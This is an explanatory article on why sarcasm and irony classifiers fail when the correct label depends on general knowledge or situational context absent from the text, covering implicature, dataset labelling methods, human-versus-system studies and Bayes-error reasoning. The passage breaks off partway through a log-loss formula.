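# Why text classifiers fail when the correct label depends on background knowledge absent from the input

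## What does it mean for a label to depend on something the text does not say?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". Some texts do not contain enough information to determine the label. Parde and Nielsen (2018), in *Detecting Sarcasm is Extremely Easy ;-)*, give the example of the one-word post "Great.", sent minutes after an election result. People who read it at that moment may well see at once whether the author is delighted or disgusted, but people who read it several days later may not. A program that receives only the text of the post has almost no evidence for either label.

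*Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2021) gives the example "I loved the movie so much that I left during the interval." This sentence also leaves something unstated, namely that people who enjoy a film usually stay to the end. Readers supply that fact, notice that the feeling and the action do not fit together, and conclude that the writer disliked the film. They can do this without knowing who wrote the sentence, when, or about which film.

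Background knowledge is what a text does not state but a reader needs in order to label it correctly. The two examples require different kinds. The film sentence requires general knowledge, meaning facts about the world, a culture or a language that hold whichever text is being labeled. "Great." requires situational context, meaning facts about that one text, such as its author, the message it answers, and when and where it appeared. Joshi, Bhattacharyya and Carman (2016) make the same distinction in their survey *Automatic Sarcasm Detection*, where they use "context" only for information beyond both the text and common knowledge.

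General knowledge can differ between countries. In one example from the survey, American readers labelled the remark "It's sunny outside and I am at work. Yay" sarcastic and Indian readers did not. The survey attributes the difference to the climate in India, where sunshine is no special reason to want the day off.

Facts that hold for everyone but change over time fall between general knowledge and situational context. Who won the election and whether the trains are running do not depend on who wrote a post, so they belong with general knowledge. But a reader has to know the post's date, which is situational context, to know which version of the facts applies. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) quotes the remark "It's been a great week for dictators. Congrats North Korea and Cuba." A reader can recognise the irony without having seen the news, since few people sincerely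 congratulate someone they call a dictator. If the remark were only the second sentence, the reader would need that week's headlines. A reader of a post that said only "Great." would need to know both the news and which side the author was on.

### How a text classifier learns and how researchers score it

Most text classifiers learn from examples. Researchers collect thousands of texts, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier until its labels match the given ones as often as possible. Then they test it on texts it was not trained on.

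Parde and Nielsen trained their sarcasm classifier on 3,998 tweets and 1,003 Amazon product reviews. Their program turned each text into a list of measurements: whether it contains "wow" or "ugh", how many punctuation marks appear in a row, whether a positive word comes shortly before a phrase for a bad situation, and how many stars the reviewer gave the product. Naive Bayes, a statistical method, then calculated how often each measurement occurred with each label in the training texts and combined these frequencies to pick the more likely label for a new text. Many later classifiers start from a language model, a network already trained to predict words in a very large body of writing, and adjust it to the labelled examples. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used a small one, DistilBERT. Both kinds of classifier usually apply a fixed rule from input to label, so two posts with identical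 input get the same label even if their writers meant different things.

To build training data, researchers often treat a tweet as sarcastic if its author added the hashtag #sarcasm, and delete the hashtag before training. Joshi and colleagues explain the method's popularity partly by the argument that only the author can say whether a tweet was sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and for an explanation of what made the first one sarcastic. Both methods record intended sarcasm, as judged by the author. Other datasets use readers' judgements and so record perceived sarcasm.

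Parde and Nielsen's test on 251 Amazon reviews illustrates how the scores work. The classifier correctly identified 71 of the 87 sarcastic reviews and missed 16. It also wrongly labeled 24 of the 164 other reviews as sarcastic and correctly labeled the remaining 140.

| | Classifier: sarcastic | Classifier: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic reviews | 71 | 16 | 87 |
| Other reviews | 24 | 140 | 164 |
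| Total | 95 | 156 | 251 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "sarcastic" labels that were right, 71 of 95, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the sarcastic reviews that it found, 71 of 87, or 0.82. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.78 here. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high score by labelling everything sarcastic, which would give perfect recall but poor precision.

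The same calculation for the label "not sarcastic" gives a precision of 140/156, a recall of 140/164, and an F1 of 0.88. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here 0.83. Researchers favour it when one label is much rarer than the other. A program that labelled every one of these reviews "not sarcastic" would be right 65% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.40 because its F1 for "sarcastic" would be zero.

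### Sarcasm, implicature and common ground

Verbal irony is deliberately saying one thing and meaning another. Scholars traditionally count sarcasm as its hostile form, which usually mocks and often says the opposite of what the speaker means. Zeng and Li (2022), in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing*, report that most computational researchers use the two words interchangeably, since even people find the boundary vague. Here, "sarcasm" covers both unless a study separates them. Situational irony differs in that it lies in events, such as a fire station burning down, and doesn't require anyone to say anything.

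In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people mean more than they say. He imagines two people talking about a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but may have implied that the friend is the sort of man who would steal, or that the colleagues are treacherous. Which one is implied depends on what the two already know about the friend. Grice called the implied part an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer works out.

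On Grice's account, hearers can work out what a speaker means but does not say because they assume the speaker is cooperating, and so trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the moment requires. When a remark plainly breaks one of these expectations, they look for something the speaker could have meant that would meet it. Grice's example of irony in *Logic and Conversation* is a man who says "X is a fine friend" after X has betrayed his secret to a business rival. His audience knows about the betrayal, so they can see that he does not believe what he is saying. He knows they can see this, so he must mean something else, most obviously that X is not a fine friend. An audience that had not heard of the betrayal would have no reason to look for another meaning and would take the sentence as a compliment.

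The same thing happens between people who talk every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry gives the example of a dispatcher in sunny Denver who asks a truck driver about the weather where he is. The driver, stuck in a blizzard, answers "The weather's lovely." If the dispatcher does not know about the blizzard, she may conclude that he will arrive on time.

Grice lists what a hearer uses to work out an implicature: the meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context of the remark, and "other items of background knowledge". The last two correspond fairly closely to situational context and general knowledge. Grice's final item is that both parties have all of this available and both know or assume that they do. The knowledge that a speaker and the intended audience share, and know they share, is now usually called common ground, a term associated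 with the psychologist Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996).

Joshi and colleagues reproduce a formula that describes a sarcastic remark by six items: the speaker, the hearer, the context, the utterance, its literal meaning and its intended meaning. For example, a teacher tells a student "That's how assignments should be done!" when the student has barely done the assignment. The remark is literally praise, but the student knows the state of the work and hears a rebuke. In the most common set-up, the classifier receives only the utterance and has to determine whether its literal and intended meanings differ.

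Writers mark their sarcasm to some extent, and how much they do depends on whom they are writing for. The psychologist Roger Kreuz proposed a principle of inferability, which *Lexical Influences on the Perception of Sarcasm* (Kreuz and Caucci, 2007) describes as the idea that speakers use sarcasm only if they are reasonably certain that their hearers will interpret it correctly. This would explain why people who know each other well use more sarcasm. It also fits an experiment in *Asymmetries in the use of verbal irony* (Kreuz and Link, 2002), in which participants read remarks more quickly, and rated them more ironic, when the speaker and the listener shared a lot of common ground.

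The principle makes classification harder because authors write for friends, followers or fellow supporters of a party, not for a classifier. When an author and their readers share a lot of common ground, the author can leave out nearly everything. A post that says only "Great." can work as sarcasm because its readers have just watched the same result come in.

*How to Be Sarcastic* (Kreuz and Glucksberg, 1989) offers a reason why strangers can follow some sarcasm. A positive remark such as "A fine friend you are" can easily be sarcastic because it alludes to the shared norm that friends should behave well. A negative remark such as "You're a terrible friend" works as sarcasm only if something earlier gives it a target, for example if the friend has just complained of being a terrible one. In the terms used here, general knowledge is often enough for sarcastic praise, whereas sarcastic blame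 needs situational context. General knowledge doesn't help with "Great." as a response to an election result, even though the word is praise, because there is no shared norm about who ought to win. After a missed flight, the same word would be much easier for a stranger to interpret.

Kreuz and Caucci also tested how well readers can detect sarcasm from wording alone. They took 100 passages from published books in which a character "said sarcastically" something, deleted the adverb, mixed in 15 ordinary passages, and had 101 students rate how likely it was that the speaker was being sarcastic. On a seven-point scale, the sarcastic passages averaged 4.85 and the others 2.89, so readers could tell the two groups apart from excerpts of about 110 words. Interjections such as "gee" or "gosh" raised the ratings but explained only about 5% of the variation, and the researchers found no significant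 effect of punctuation or of adjectives and adverbs. They considered the results encouraging for software that detects sarcasm. The results are somewhat encouraging, but novelists write for strangers and so have good reason to leave clues, which is much less true of someone posting to friends.

### Where the missing knowledge can be

For a given classifier and text, the knowledge needed to determine the label can be in the input, in the model's stored knowledge, or in neither.

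The information a label depends on is in the input when the text, or something that accompanies it, contains that information. The survey *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024) gives "I love being ignored" as a case of explicit incongruity, where a positive word and a negative word appear together. A reader still has to know that being ignored is unpleasant, but that is part of the word's meaning, and a classifier can get it from a dictionary of positive and negative words. "Zero visibility in fog makes driving easy" is harder because the sentence leaves out the negative part, the danger of an accident. Chakrabarty, Ghosh, Muresan and colleagues (2020), in *R³*, note that adding a few words about three cracked ribs to this sentence makes the sarcasm more explicit. The added words put a piece of general knowledge into the text. The input can also include situational context, such as the star rating of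 a particular review in Parde and Nielsen's classifier. A single star next to glowing praise is a strong hint of sarcasm.

Stored knowledge is what a language model has absorbed into its parameters during training. *ProCrit* (2026), which describes a method for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, includes a post whose text welcomes back Alan Rickman as "founder of mughal empire". The model's analysis adds that Rickman was a British actor who died in 2016 and that Babur founded the Mughal Empire, neither of which is in the post, and it treats the mismatch as a sign of sarcasm. A classifier without such knowledge can miss the sarcasm. Parde and Nielsen judged that 63 of the 127 sarcastic tweets their classifier missed required knowledge of the world, as did 7 of the 16 missed reviews. One of the tweets was about a ten-year-old niece who texts to announce that she is now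 taller than the person tweeting. The joke is obvious to an adult, but a program can't detect it by counting exclamation marks and positive words.

A model's stored knowledge also ends at the date of its training data, so it may include last year's election but cannot include this morning's train strike. Engineers can have a system look up such facts when a text comes in, which is called retrieval. For example, the system in *Nek Minit* (2025) runs a web search on the Indian television series *Crime Patrol* to explain a remark that mentions it.

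For the remaining texts, the knowledge is in neither place. Parde and Nielsen found 23 tweets among the missed ones that no longer conveyed any sarcasm once the hashtag was removed. One reads "Some people know how to really make you feel valued". Recognizing the sarcasm requires knowing how a particular person treated the author that day, which no amount of general knowledge would reveal. The same problem arises when a classifier receives only the word "Great.", and one can calculate how many errors even the best possible classifier must then make. If the classifier also received the time of the post, the election result and the author's earlier posts about the candidates, the correct label might be clear.

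## What do people need to know to judge such texts?

People who see only the text of a post are in much the same position as a classifier. *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014) measured how often such readers want to know more. The researchers collected 3,020 comments from six forums on Reddit, a site where people discuss news stories and other links. The forums were about US politics, conservatism, progressivism, atheism, Christianity and technology. Three university students each marked every sentence in the comments as ironic or not. The researchers deliberately gave them little guidance about what counts as irony, partly to see how far people agree without it.

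The students first saw only the comment. If that was not enough, they could press a button to see its context, which was the surrounding discussion, the page that discussion linked to, and the author's earlier comments. They had to answer before the context appeared and again afterwards, and say how confident they were. On average they asked for context on 30% of comments. One student did so for 12% and another for 56%, so how much context a text needs depends partly on who is reading it. A student may ask less often because they follow politics closely or because they are content to guess, and the figures do not show which.

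The context often changed the students' answers. One student went from "ironic" to "not ironic" on 86 comments, and all three were more confident after seeing the context. Nobody asked the commenters what they had meant, so we can't tell whether the second answers were right more often than the first.

All three students asked for context on a comment about Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator. It began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and continued "Really made the republicans look like the sane ones." The talkathon was presumably the speech of about 21 hours that Cruz gave in the Senate in September 2013 against President Obama's health care law. Knowing about the speech isn't enough to tell what the commenter thought of it, since Americans disagreed about it. The comment came from the forum for conservatives, where praise of Cruz would usually be sincere. But the commenter had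 repeatedly criticized Cruz in earlier posts, writing for example that "Ted Cruz is no Ronald Reagan." After looking at the context, all three students judged the comment ironic. Knowing only the forum would probably have moved a reader towards the opposite answer, so partial context can be more misleading than none.

Two students gave the same answer on about 84% of sentences. But most sentences on Reddit are plainly not ironic, and two people who mostly answered "not ironic" without reading anything would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The students' average kappa was 0.341, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 76% of sentences, and that the students closed about a third of the gap between that and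 100%.

### Did the classifier fail where the readers needed help?

Wallace and colleagues then tested whether the comments that sent students to the button tended to be the ironic ones. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event (its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen) vary with other factors. The first equation was:

log-odds of a request = β₀ + β₁ × irony

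Here a request means that at least one student asked for context on the comment, and irony is 1 if any student's final labels marked a sentence in it as ironic and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β₁ was 1.508 (95% confidence interval 1.326 to 1.690), so the odds of a request were about e^1.508 ≈ 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student judged ironic.

The researchers concluded that words and punctuation are often not enough to recognise irony. That is plausible, but the result has other possible explanations. Students had a reason to press the button when they already suspected irony, but not when they read a plain statement of fact. Longer comments are also more likely both to contain an ironic sentence and to prompt a request, and the equation has no term for length.

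For the second test they trained a classifier that learned weights for up to 50,000 common words and word pairs, and for punctuation and emoticons. Its strongest clues included an exclamation mark, "yeah", "oh" and "shocked", and its F1 score for irony was 0.383. The researchers then asked where it went wrong:

log-odds of an error = θ₀ + θ₁ × irony + θ₂ × request

The estimate of θ₂ was 0.971, with an interval from 0.810 to 1.133, so the classifier's odds of an error were about 2.6 times as high on comments for which a student had wanted context, after allowing for whether the comment was ironic.

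This shows that people and the classifier tended to have trouble with the same comments, but not that context would have helped the classifier, which never received any. The classifier also only counted words, so it lacked general knowledge as well as situational context. A more capable model might have labelled some of the same comments correctly from the text alone. The evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than the "probably" in the paper's title.

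Because the students chose when to look at context, its effect is hard to isolate. In *Putting Sarcasm Detection into Context*, Abercrombie and Hovy (2016) controlled what each reader saw. They took 300 pairs of tweets, each a message and a reply, and asked 60 native English speakers whether the replies were sarcastic. Some readers saw only the reply. Others also saw the replier's profile, the profile of the person answered, the original message, or all three.

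Agreement was highest among readers who saw only the reply. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.35, compared with 0.18 for readers who saw everything. However, readers came closest to the researchers' own labels when they saw the message that the reply answered, and did worst when they saw everything. Higher agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy, because two readers who take a sarcastic reply at face value agree with each other and are both wrong. The experiment was small, with about 60 exchanges for each kind of context and two readers for each exchange, and Abercrombie and Hovy suspected that some volunteers answered carelessly. Still, it suggests that one relevant piece of context can help readers more than a whole profile.

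### Whose judgement does the label record?

In both experiments, correctness was judged by the sarcasm a reader perceived, not the sarcasm the writer intended. The two can differ in either direction, as *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) illustrates with 7,036 replies to everyday situations. The writers rated the sarcasm of their own replies from 1 to 6, and four to six observers rated it too.

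In one situation, a friend who once spent half a year in Japan keeps explaining how people eat there, and the reply is "That's cool to hear!" The reply's writer rated it 1, meaning not at all sarcastic, but observers rated it 6. In another, a friend asks about the plan for a date and gets the answer "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The writer rated this answer 6, and observers rated it 1. It is hard to see how an observer could have found the sarcasm in that sentence.

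Which judgement is needed depends on the purpose. *iSarcasm* argues that finding out people's opinions requires knowing the author's intention, while detecting hate speech also requires knowing how different audiences may take a remark.

### Four ways of labelling, and what they leave out

Collecting tweets by their hashtags gives researchers the author's own judgement with little effort. But authors often add #sarcasm because they think readers might otherwise miss it. Sarcasm that an author's friends would understand without help tends to go untagged, so it is either left out of the collection or included as an example of sincerity. None of the tweets that people supplied for *iSarcasm* carried #sarcasm or a similar tag. Some tweets carry the tag only because they mention sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

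Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, collected 3,000 tweets with #irony, #sarcasm or #not for a competition in irony detection. Three linguistics students each checked a third of the tweets, and they judged 604 in total not to be ironic. On a sample of 100 tweets, the checkers reached a kappa of 0.72, about twice that of the Reddit students. But the checkers had detailed guidelines and could probably see the hashtags, which the organisers removed before distributing the data.

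Under those guidelines, a tweet counted as non-ironic if it lacked the context to be sure, so some tweets that their authors had marked as ironic probably got the opposite label. The organisers went further with the test set. They started with 958 tweets, half of them ironic, and removed those whose irony a reader could understand only with additional context. Of the 784 that remained, 40% were ironic, so they had removed about a third of the ironic tweets (some 165 of 479) and hardly any of the others. The competition therefore tested systems mainly on irony that a stranger can recognise.

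Reddit users have a custom of ending sarcastic comments with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this tag to build SARC, a collection of 533 million comments, about 1.3 million of them tagged. They kept only comments by people who had already used "/s", since a missing tag means little if the commenter has never heard of it. They also left out everything written in response to a tagged comment, because Reddit users often answer sarcasm with unmarked sarcasm.

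These filters cannot recover sarcasm that its author thought too obvious to tag. Khodak and colleagues read 500 untagged comments in context and found that 2% were clearly sarcastic. That is only ten comments, so the figure is rough, but tagged comments make up just 0.25% of the collection. If the sample is typical, SARC contains about eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one. The researchers note that this matters little for a dataset with equal numbers of tagged and untagged comments, because only about one in fifty of the untagged ones would have the wrong label. If sarcasm is as rare in the data as it is on Reddit, however, more sarcastic comments are labelled wrongly than correctly.

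Khodak and colleagues also found that 0.927% of Reddit authors used a sarcasm tag in a sample from July 2014, compared with 0.002% of Twitter authors. They suggest that Reddit users, who are mostly anonymous, mark sarcasm more often because they cannot rely on common ground to make it understood. This fits Kreuz's principle that speakers use sarcasm when they expect hearers to understand it, since a tag lets strangers recognize sarcasm without that common ground.

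A tagged comment can still be impossible to judge without its tag. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, includes sarcasm questions from SARC and reports that readers can understand many of SARC's comments only with the image or article that accompanied the post. It therefore dropped every comment shorter than 100 characters and every one without a reply, which left 679 of 64,666. These rules must also have removed many clear comments, so the remaining 1% is not an estimate of the share that people can judge alone.

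Outside annotators can label any text, whether or not its author tagged it as sarcastic, but they miss some sarcasm and label some remarks as sarcastic that weren't meant that way. They also often disagree with one another. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017), agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.23 for sarcasm, compared with 0.68 for whether a post expressed disagreement. In earlier work, the same researchers counted a post as sarcastic if two annotators said so, which treated posts with one such vote the same as posts with none.

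The remaining method is to ask the people who wrote the texts. *iSarcasm* contains sarcasm that an outsider would have almost no chance of finding. One person tweeted thanks to a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The person's explanation was that the writer had berated them there in front of a large audience. But this method leaves texts out as well. The researchers rejected tweets whose sarcasm depended on a picture and tweets of fewer than five words, so "Great." could not have been included. They kept 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets that people sent in, and all but one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic ones. Most of the rejections therefore probably came from the linguist who read each sarcastic tweet and rejected those whose explanations were unclear or unjustified.

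Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, used the same approach for iSarcasmEval, a competition in English and Arabic. But the survey platform restricted the collection of participants' own tweets, so for the English test they asked people to write new sarcastic texts. They had already collected all the Arabic sarcasm this way. People writing sarcasm for a survey aren't addressing friends or followers and have good reason to make the joke clear to a stranger, so these texts probably depend less on context than the sarcasm people post.

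The Arabic non-sarcastic texts came from an older collection of tweets and included only those that every outside annotator had called non-sarcastic. The Arabic data therefore combine writers' judgements for the sarcastic label with readers' judgements for the non-sarcastic one, and they contain no sincere tweet that an annotator had mistaken for sarcasm. The researchers also judged that a large part of the roughly 2,000 Arabic texts people had written as sarcastic were not really sarcastic, and hired native speakers to check them.

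### How well do readers recover what authors meant?

For *iSarcasm*, three outside annotators labelled each tweet in a test sample, and the researchers took the majority vote. The annotators recognised 61 of the 87 tweets that their writers had called sarcastic. They also called 50 of the other 372 tweets sarcastic, which gives a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.616. The kappa between pairs of annotators was between 0.36 and 0.39, close to that of the Reddit students, even though the researchers had chosen annotators of the same gender and country to reduce disagreement.

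People do much better when they have something to compare. Khodak and colleagues showed five people pairs of replies to the same Reddit comment, along with the preceding discussion, and asked which reply in each pair had carried the sarcasm marker "/s". Individuals were right 81.6% of the time and the majority vote 92.0%, against 50% for guessing. The researchers expected unfamiliar topics to make the task harder, so they repeated the test using only comments from the politics forum, which all five people knew enough about. Individuals scored 83.0% and the majority 85.0%. Each test had only 100 pairs, so the differences between the two tests could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether knowing the topic helps.

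In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) compared people with the winning systems from iSarcasmEval. For each language, five native speakers labelled each of 1,400 texts, 200 of which were sarcastic. In a second task, they saw a sarcastic text next to a plain version by the same author and had to say which was sarcastic.

| | English, F1 for "sarcastic" | Arabic, F1 for "sarcastic" | English pairs, correct | Arabic pairs, correct |
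|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single readers | 0.523 | 0.525 | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Majority of five readers | 0.613 | 0.665 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Best system in 2022 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Individual readers scored below the best system in all four comparisons, and on single English texts they also scored below the second- and third-placed systems. The readers' majority vote came first each time, although by a very small margin on single English texts. A majority vote of the five best systems did worse than the best system alone. The researchers infer that readers know different things and can fill each other's gaps, while the systems mostly make the same mistakes.

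People and systems with similar F1 scores can also make quite different errors. On the English texts, a majority of readers recognized 161 of the 200 sarcastic ones, and the best system found 128. But the readers also wrongly called 164 of the 1,200 other texts sarcastic, compared with 95 for the system. The paper describes people as better at identifying both kinds of text, but its own counts for the non-sarcastic English texts contradict this. On the Arabic texts, the system found more of the 200 sarcastic ones than the readers did, 176 compared with 150, but it also wrongly flagged more of the others, 249 compared with 101.

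Abu Farha and colleagues then sorted the sarcastic English texts by what made them sarcastic. They judged that 50 required context about the speaker and 31 required world knowledge. One text, "Biden is a great President like none other we have had", could be sincere or sarcastic depending on the writer's politics. Readers missed 27 of these 81 texts, or a third, and about a tenth of the rest. The system missed 44 of the 81, more than half, and about a quarter of the rest. This is some of the clearest evidence that missing knowledge causes errors in both people and classifiers, though the researchers devised the categories after looking at the errors. "Requires context" is also a loose description, since the majority of readers still got 36 of the 50 speaker-dependent texts right, presumably by guessing what the writer thought.

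Missing context also leads readers to find sarcasm where there was none. Most readers called "Good for her" sarcastic, though it was sincere. An author's own label can also be doubtful. One person complained of losing a follower after mentioning being unwell, ended with "Dontcha love Twitter", and labelled the text non-sarcastic. The researchers suspect that the label was a mistake.

Jang and Frassinelli examined whether the speaker's annoyance helps explain why observers miss some sarcasm. When speakers rated both their annoyance and their sarcasm high, or both low, observers who judged the annoyance correctly also came closer to the speaker's rating of the sarcasm. When the two ratings did not match, as when a cheerful person was being sarcastic, judging the mood correctly no longer helped. In those cases observers did not know the speaker's reason for being sarcastic, and knowing the speaker's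 feelings did not tell them.

Classifiers' scores also depend on whether they are measured against the observers' labels or the speakers', as an earlier experiment with authors' posting histories had found. Jang and Frassinelli trained BERT, a language model, on the labelled replies. In the cases where annoyance and sarcasm matched, it scored 0.77 against the observers' labels and 0.72 against the speakers'. Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-generating model that they used without such training, scored 0.59 against the observers' labels and 0.64 against the speakers'.

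### Readers from different backgrounds

If readers rely on common ground, those who share more of it with an author should judge the author's texts more accurately. Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, tested this with 240 tweets by British women and American men aged 25 to 34, who labeled which of their own tweets were sarcastic. Other British women of that age recovered the British women's labels with an F1 of 0.640, while American men over 45 scored 0.526. Scores were lower on the American men's tweets, at 0.484 for readers of the same background and 0.404 for British women over 45, a difference that was not statistically significant.

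Oprea and Magdy changed one trait at a time to find out which mattered. For the British women's tweets, the score fell to 0.548 if the readers were over 45 and to 0.549 if English was not their first language. Readers who differed only in gender or only in country did not do significantly worse. The paper's abstract lists country among the significant influences, but its results do not support this. Britain and the United States are culturally fairly similar, so a small effect here is weak evidence about more distant cultures.

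The researchers then sent readers to the tweets on Twitter, where they could see the surrounding posts and the author's profile. On the British women's tweets, the F1 stayed at 0.640 for readers who shared the women's background, but rose from 0.526 to 0.601 for American men over 45 and from 0.549 to 0.591 for non-native speakers. On the American men's tweets, the readers with the least in common with the authors also gained the most, from 0.404 to 0.498. Situational context seems to have partly made up for the common ground these readers lacked. However, it did not help British women over 45 reading the younger women's tweets, and each group of authors supplied only 30 sarcastic tweets, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

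*How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) reports on two Indian linguists who relabelled 2,278 tweets that Americans had already labelled. The linguists agreed with each other (kappa 0.686) more than with the American labels (0.524 and 0.508). The American annotators' average kappa with one another had been 0.81.

Much of the difficulty came from missing general knowledge. A forum post about Terri Schiavo said that she was "fully aware" of everything President Bush had done for her. The bitter sarcasm is obvious to anyone who remembers that Schiavo was a severely brain-damaged woman whose feeding tube became the subject of a national political dispute. The Indian linguists had to look her up. They also marked as sincere a tweet that claimed to love being sent home after two hours at work, because they did not think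 of the long commute that made this annoying. Another tweet predicted "free flowing football" from two West Ham players they had never heard of. Many Americans would not have known the players either, so an apparent cultural difference sometimes only reflects which sports people follow.

Because the linguists knew they were looking for sarcasm, they also came to suspect it in every sentence. This may partly explain why readers in other studies find so much sarcasm that nobody intended.

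Differences within one language can matter as much as those between countries. In Abu Farha and colleagues' comparison, the Arabic readers missed 8 of 21 sarcastic texts that relied on words from a particular dialect, while the system missed one. The researchers suggest that the billion tweets used to train the system's language model included some dialects that the readers did not know.

Finally, Joshi and colleagues tested whether the Indian linguists' labels would produce a worse classifier. They trained one version on the American labels and another on the Indian ones, and tested both against the American labels. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sarcastic text above a random non-sarcastic one. For the tweets, AUC was 0.816 with the American labels and 0.771 with the Indian ones. For the forum posts, it was 0.734 and 0.669. Neither drop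 was statistically significant, and the researchers found this encouraging for anyone who hires annotators abroad. But the classifier used only the words in a text, so it could not have used the facts about Terri Schiavo's case, whoever supplied the labels. The test therefore had little chance of showing how much annotators' knowledge matters.

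## When is the missing information beyond any classifier's reach?

When authors mean different things by the same words, a classifier that receives only the words must get some of their posts wrong, no matter how much it has learned. How many it must get wrong depends on how the correct labels are split among identical posts.

In an invented example, 100 people post the single word "Great." after an election result, and 30 of them are being sarcastic. A classifier that receives only the word does best by labelling every post "not sarcastic", which gets 70 right. Labelling a random 30 posts sarcastic, to match the true proportion, gets only about 58 right, because most of those 30 will be sincere.

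More generally, let x be an input and P(y|x) the share of texts with that input whose correct label is y. The best conceivable classifier picks the label with the largest share and is wrong about the rest. Averaging over all inputs gives the lowest possible error, which statisticians call the Bayes error:

lowest possible error = E[1 − max P(y|x)]

The maximum is over the labels, and E is the average over inputs. For "Great." the result is 1 − 0.7, or 30%.

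The same limit applies outside sarcasm. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) derives it for programs that try to diagnose pupils' algebra mistakes. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign, or multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4, so a program that sees only the answer cannot be sure which one the pupil made. The limit also applies to programs that make random choices.

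The lowest possible error limits accuracy, but other scores have different limits. Labelling a random 30% of the "Great." posts sarcastic gives lower accuracy than the best rule but a higher macro-F1, about 0.50 against 0.41.

A second measure, conditional entropy, expresses how uncertain the label remains once the input is known:

H(Y|X) = E[−Σ P(y|x) log₂ P(y|x)]

The sum is over the labels, and the result is in bits. With two labels, the entropy for an input is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when both labels are equally likely. For "Great." it is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or 0.88 bits.

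### What knowing the author's side adds

Suppose the classifier's input also includes which candidate each author backed. Of the 100 authors, 35 backed the loser, and 28 of these were sarcastic. The other 65 backed the winner, and 2 of them were sarcastic, perhaps because they disliked their own candidate.

| Input | Sarcastic | Sincere | Best label | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great.", author backed the loser | 28 | 7 | sarcastic | 28 |
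| "Great.", author backed the winner | 2 | 63 | not sarcastic | 63 |
| "Great." alone | 30 | 70 | not sarcastic | 70 |

The best rule now gets 28 + 63 = 91 posts right, so the lowest possible error falls from 30% to 9%. The entropy is 0.72 bits for the loser's supporters and 0.20 bits for the winner's. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.38 bits, down from 0.88.

Context can never raise the best classifier's error rate, because a classifier can ignore context that doesn't help. For a given text, P(y|x) is the average of P(y|x,z) over the possible contexts z. The highest label probability without context therefore cannot exceed the average of the highest label probabilities with it, so the best classifier with context is right at least as often as the best one without it. Context can't raise the label's conditional entropy either, because the reduction equals the mutual information between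 label and context given the text, which is never negative.

Context can also be informative without improving accuracy. Suppose that 50 of the posts came from phones and 50 from computers, and that 20 of the phone posts and 10 of the computer posts were sarcastic. Knowing the device lowers the entropy of the label from 0.88 to 0.85 bits. But "not sarcastic" is still the likelier label in both groups, so the best rule still gets 70 posts right. Accuracy improves only if the context changes the likelier label for some of the texts, so context that doesn't improve accuracy may still be relevant.

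These results hold only on average. Knowing the author's side corrects the labels of 28 posts, but it also makes the classifier mislabel the posts of the 7 people who backed the loser and sincerely wrote "Great.", perhaps because they had changed their minds. Knowing the forum would have misled readers of the comment about Ted Cruz in the same way.

The results also describe the best possible classifier, whereas real classifiers have to learn from limited data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that describing each case in more detail makes a model harder to fit, so it needs more examples. In the election example, a classifier given only the text estimates one proportion from 100 posts. If it is also given the author's side, it has to estimate two proportions, one of them from only 35 posts. If the context is an author's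 entire posting history, almost every input is unique. The theorem is also consistent with the volunteers judging replies worst when they saw the most context, because people don't necessarily use context in the best way.

### Why more examples do not help

Most classifiers produce a probability for each label, and training usually minimises the log loss. For each text, this loss is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. If the classifier gives every "Great." post a probability q of being sarcastic, its average loss is:

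−0.3 log₂ q − 0.7 log₂ (1 − q)

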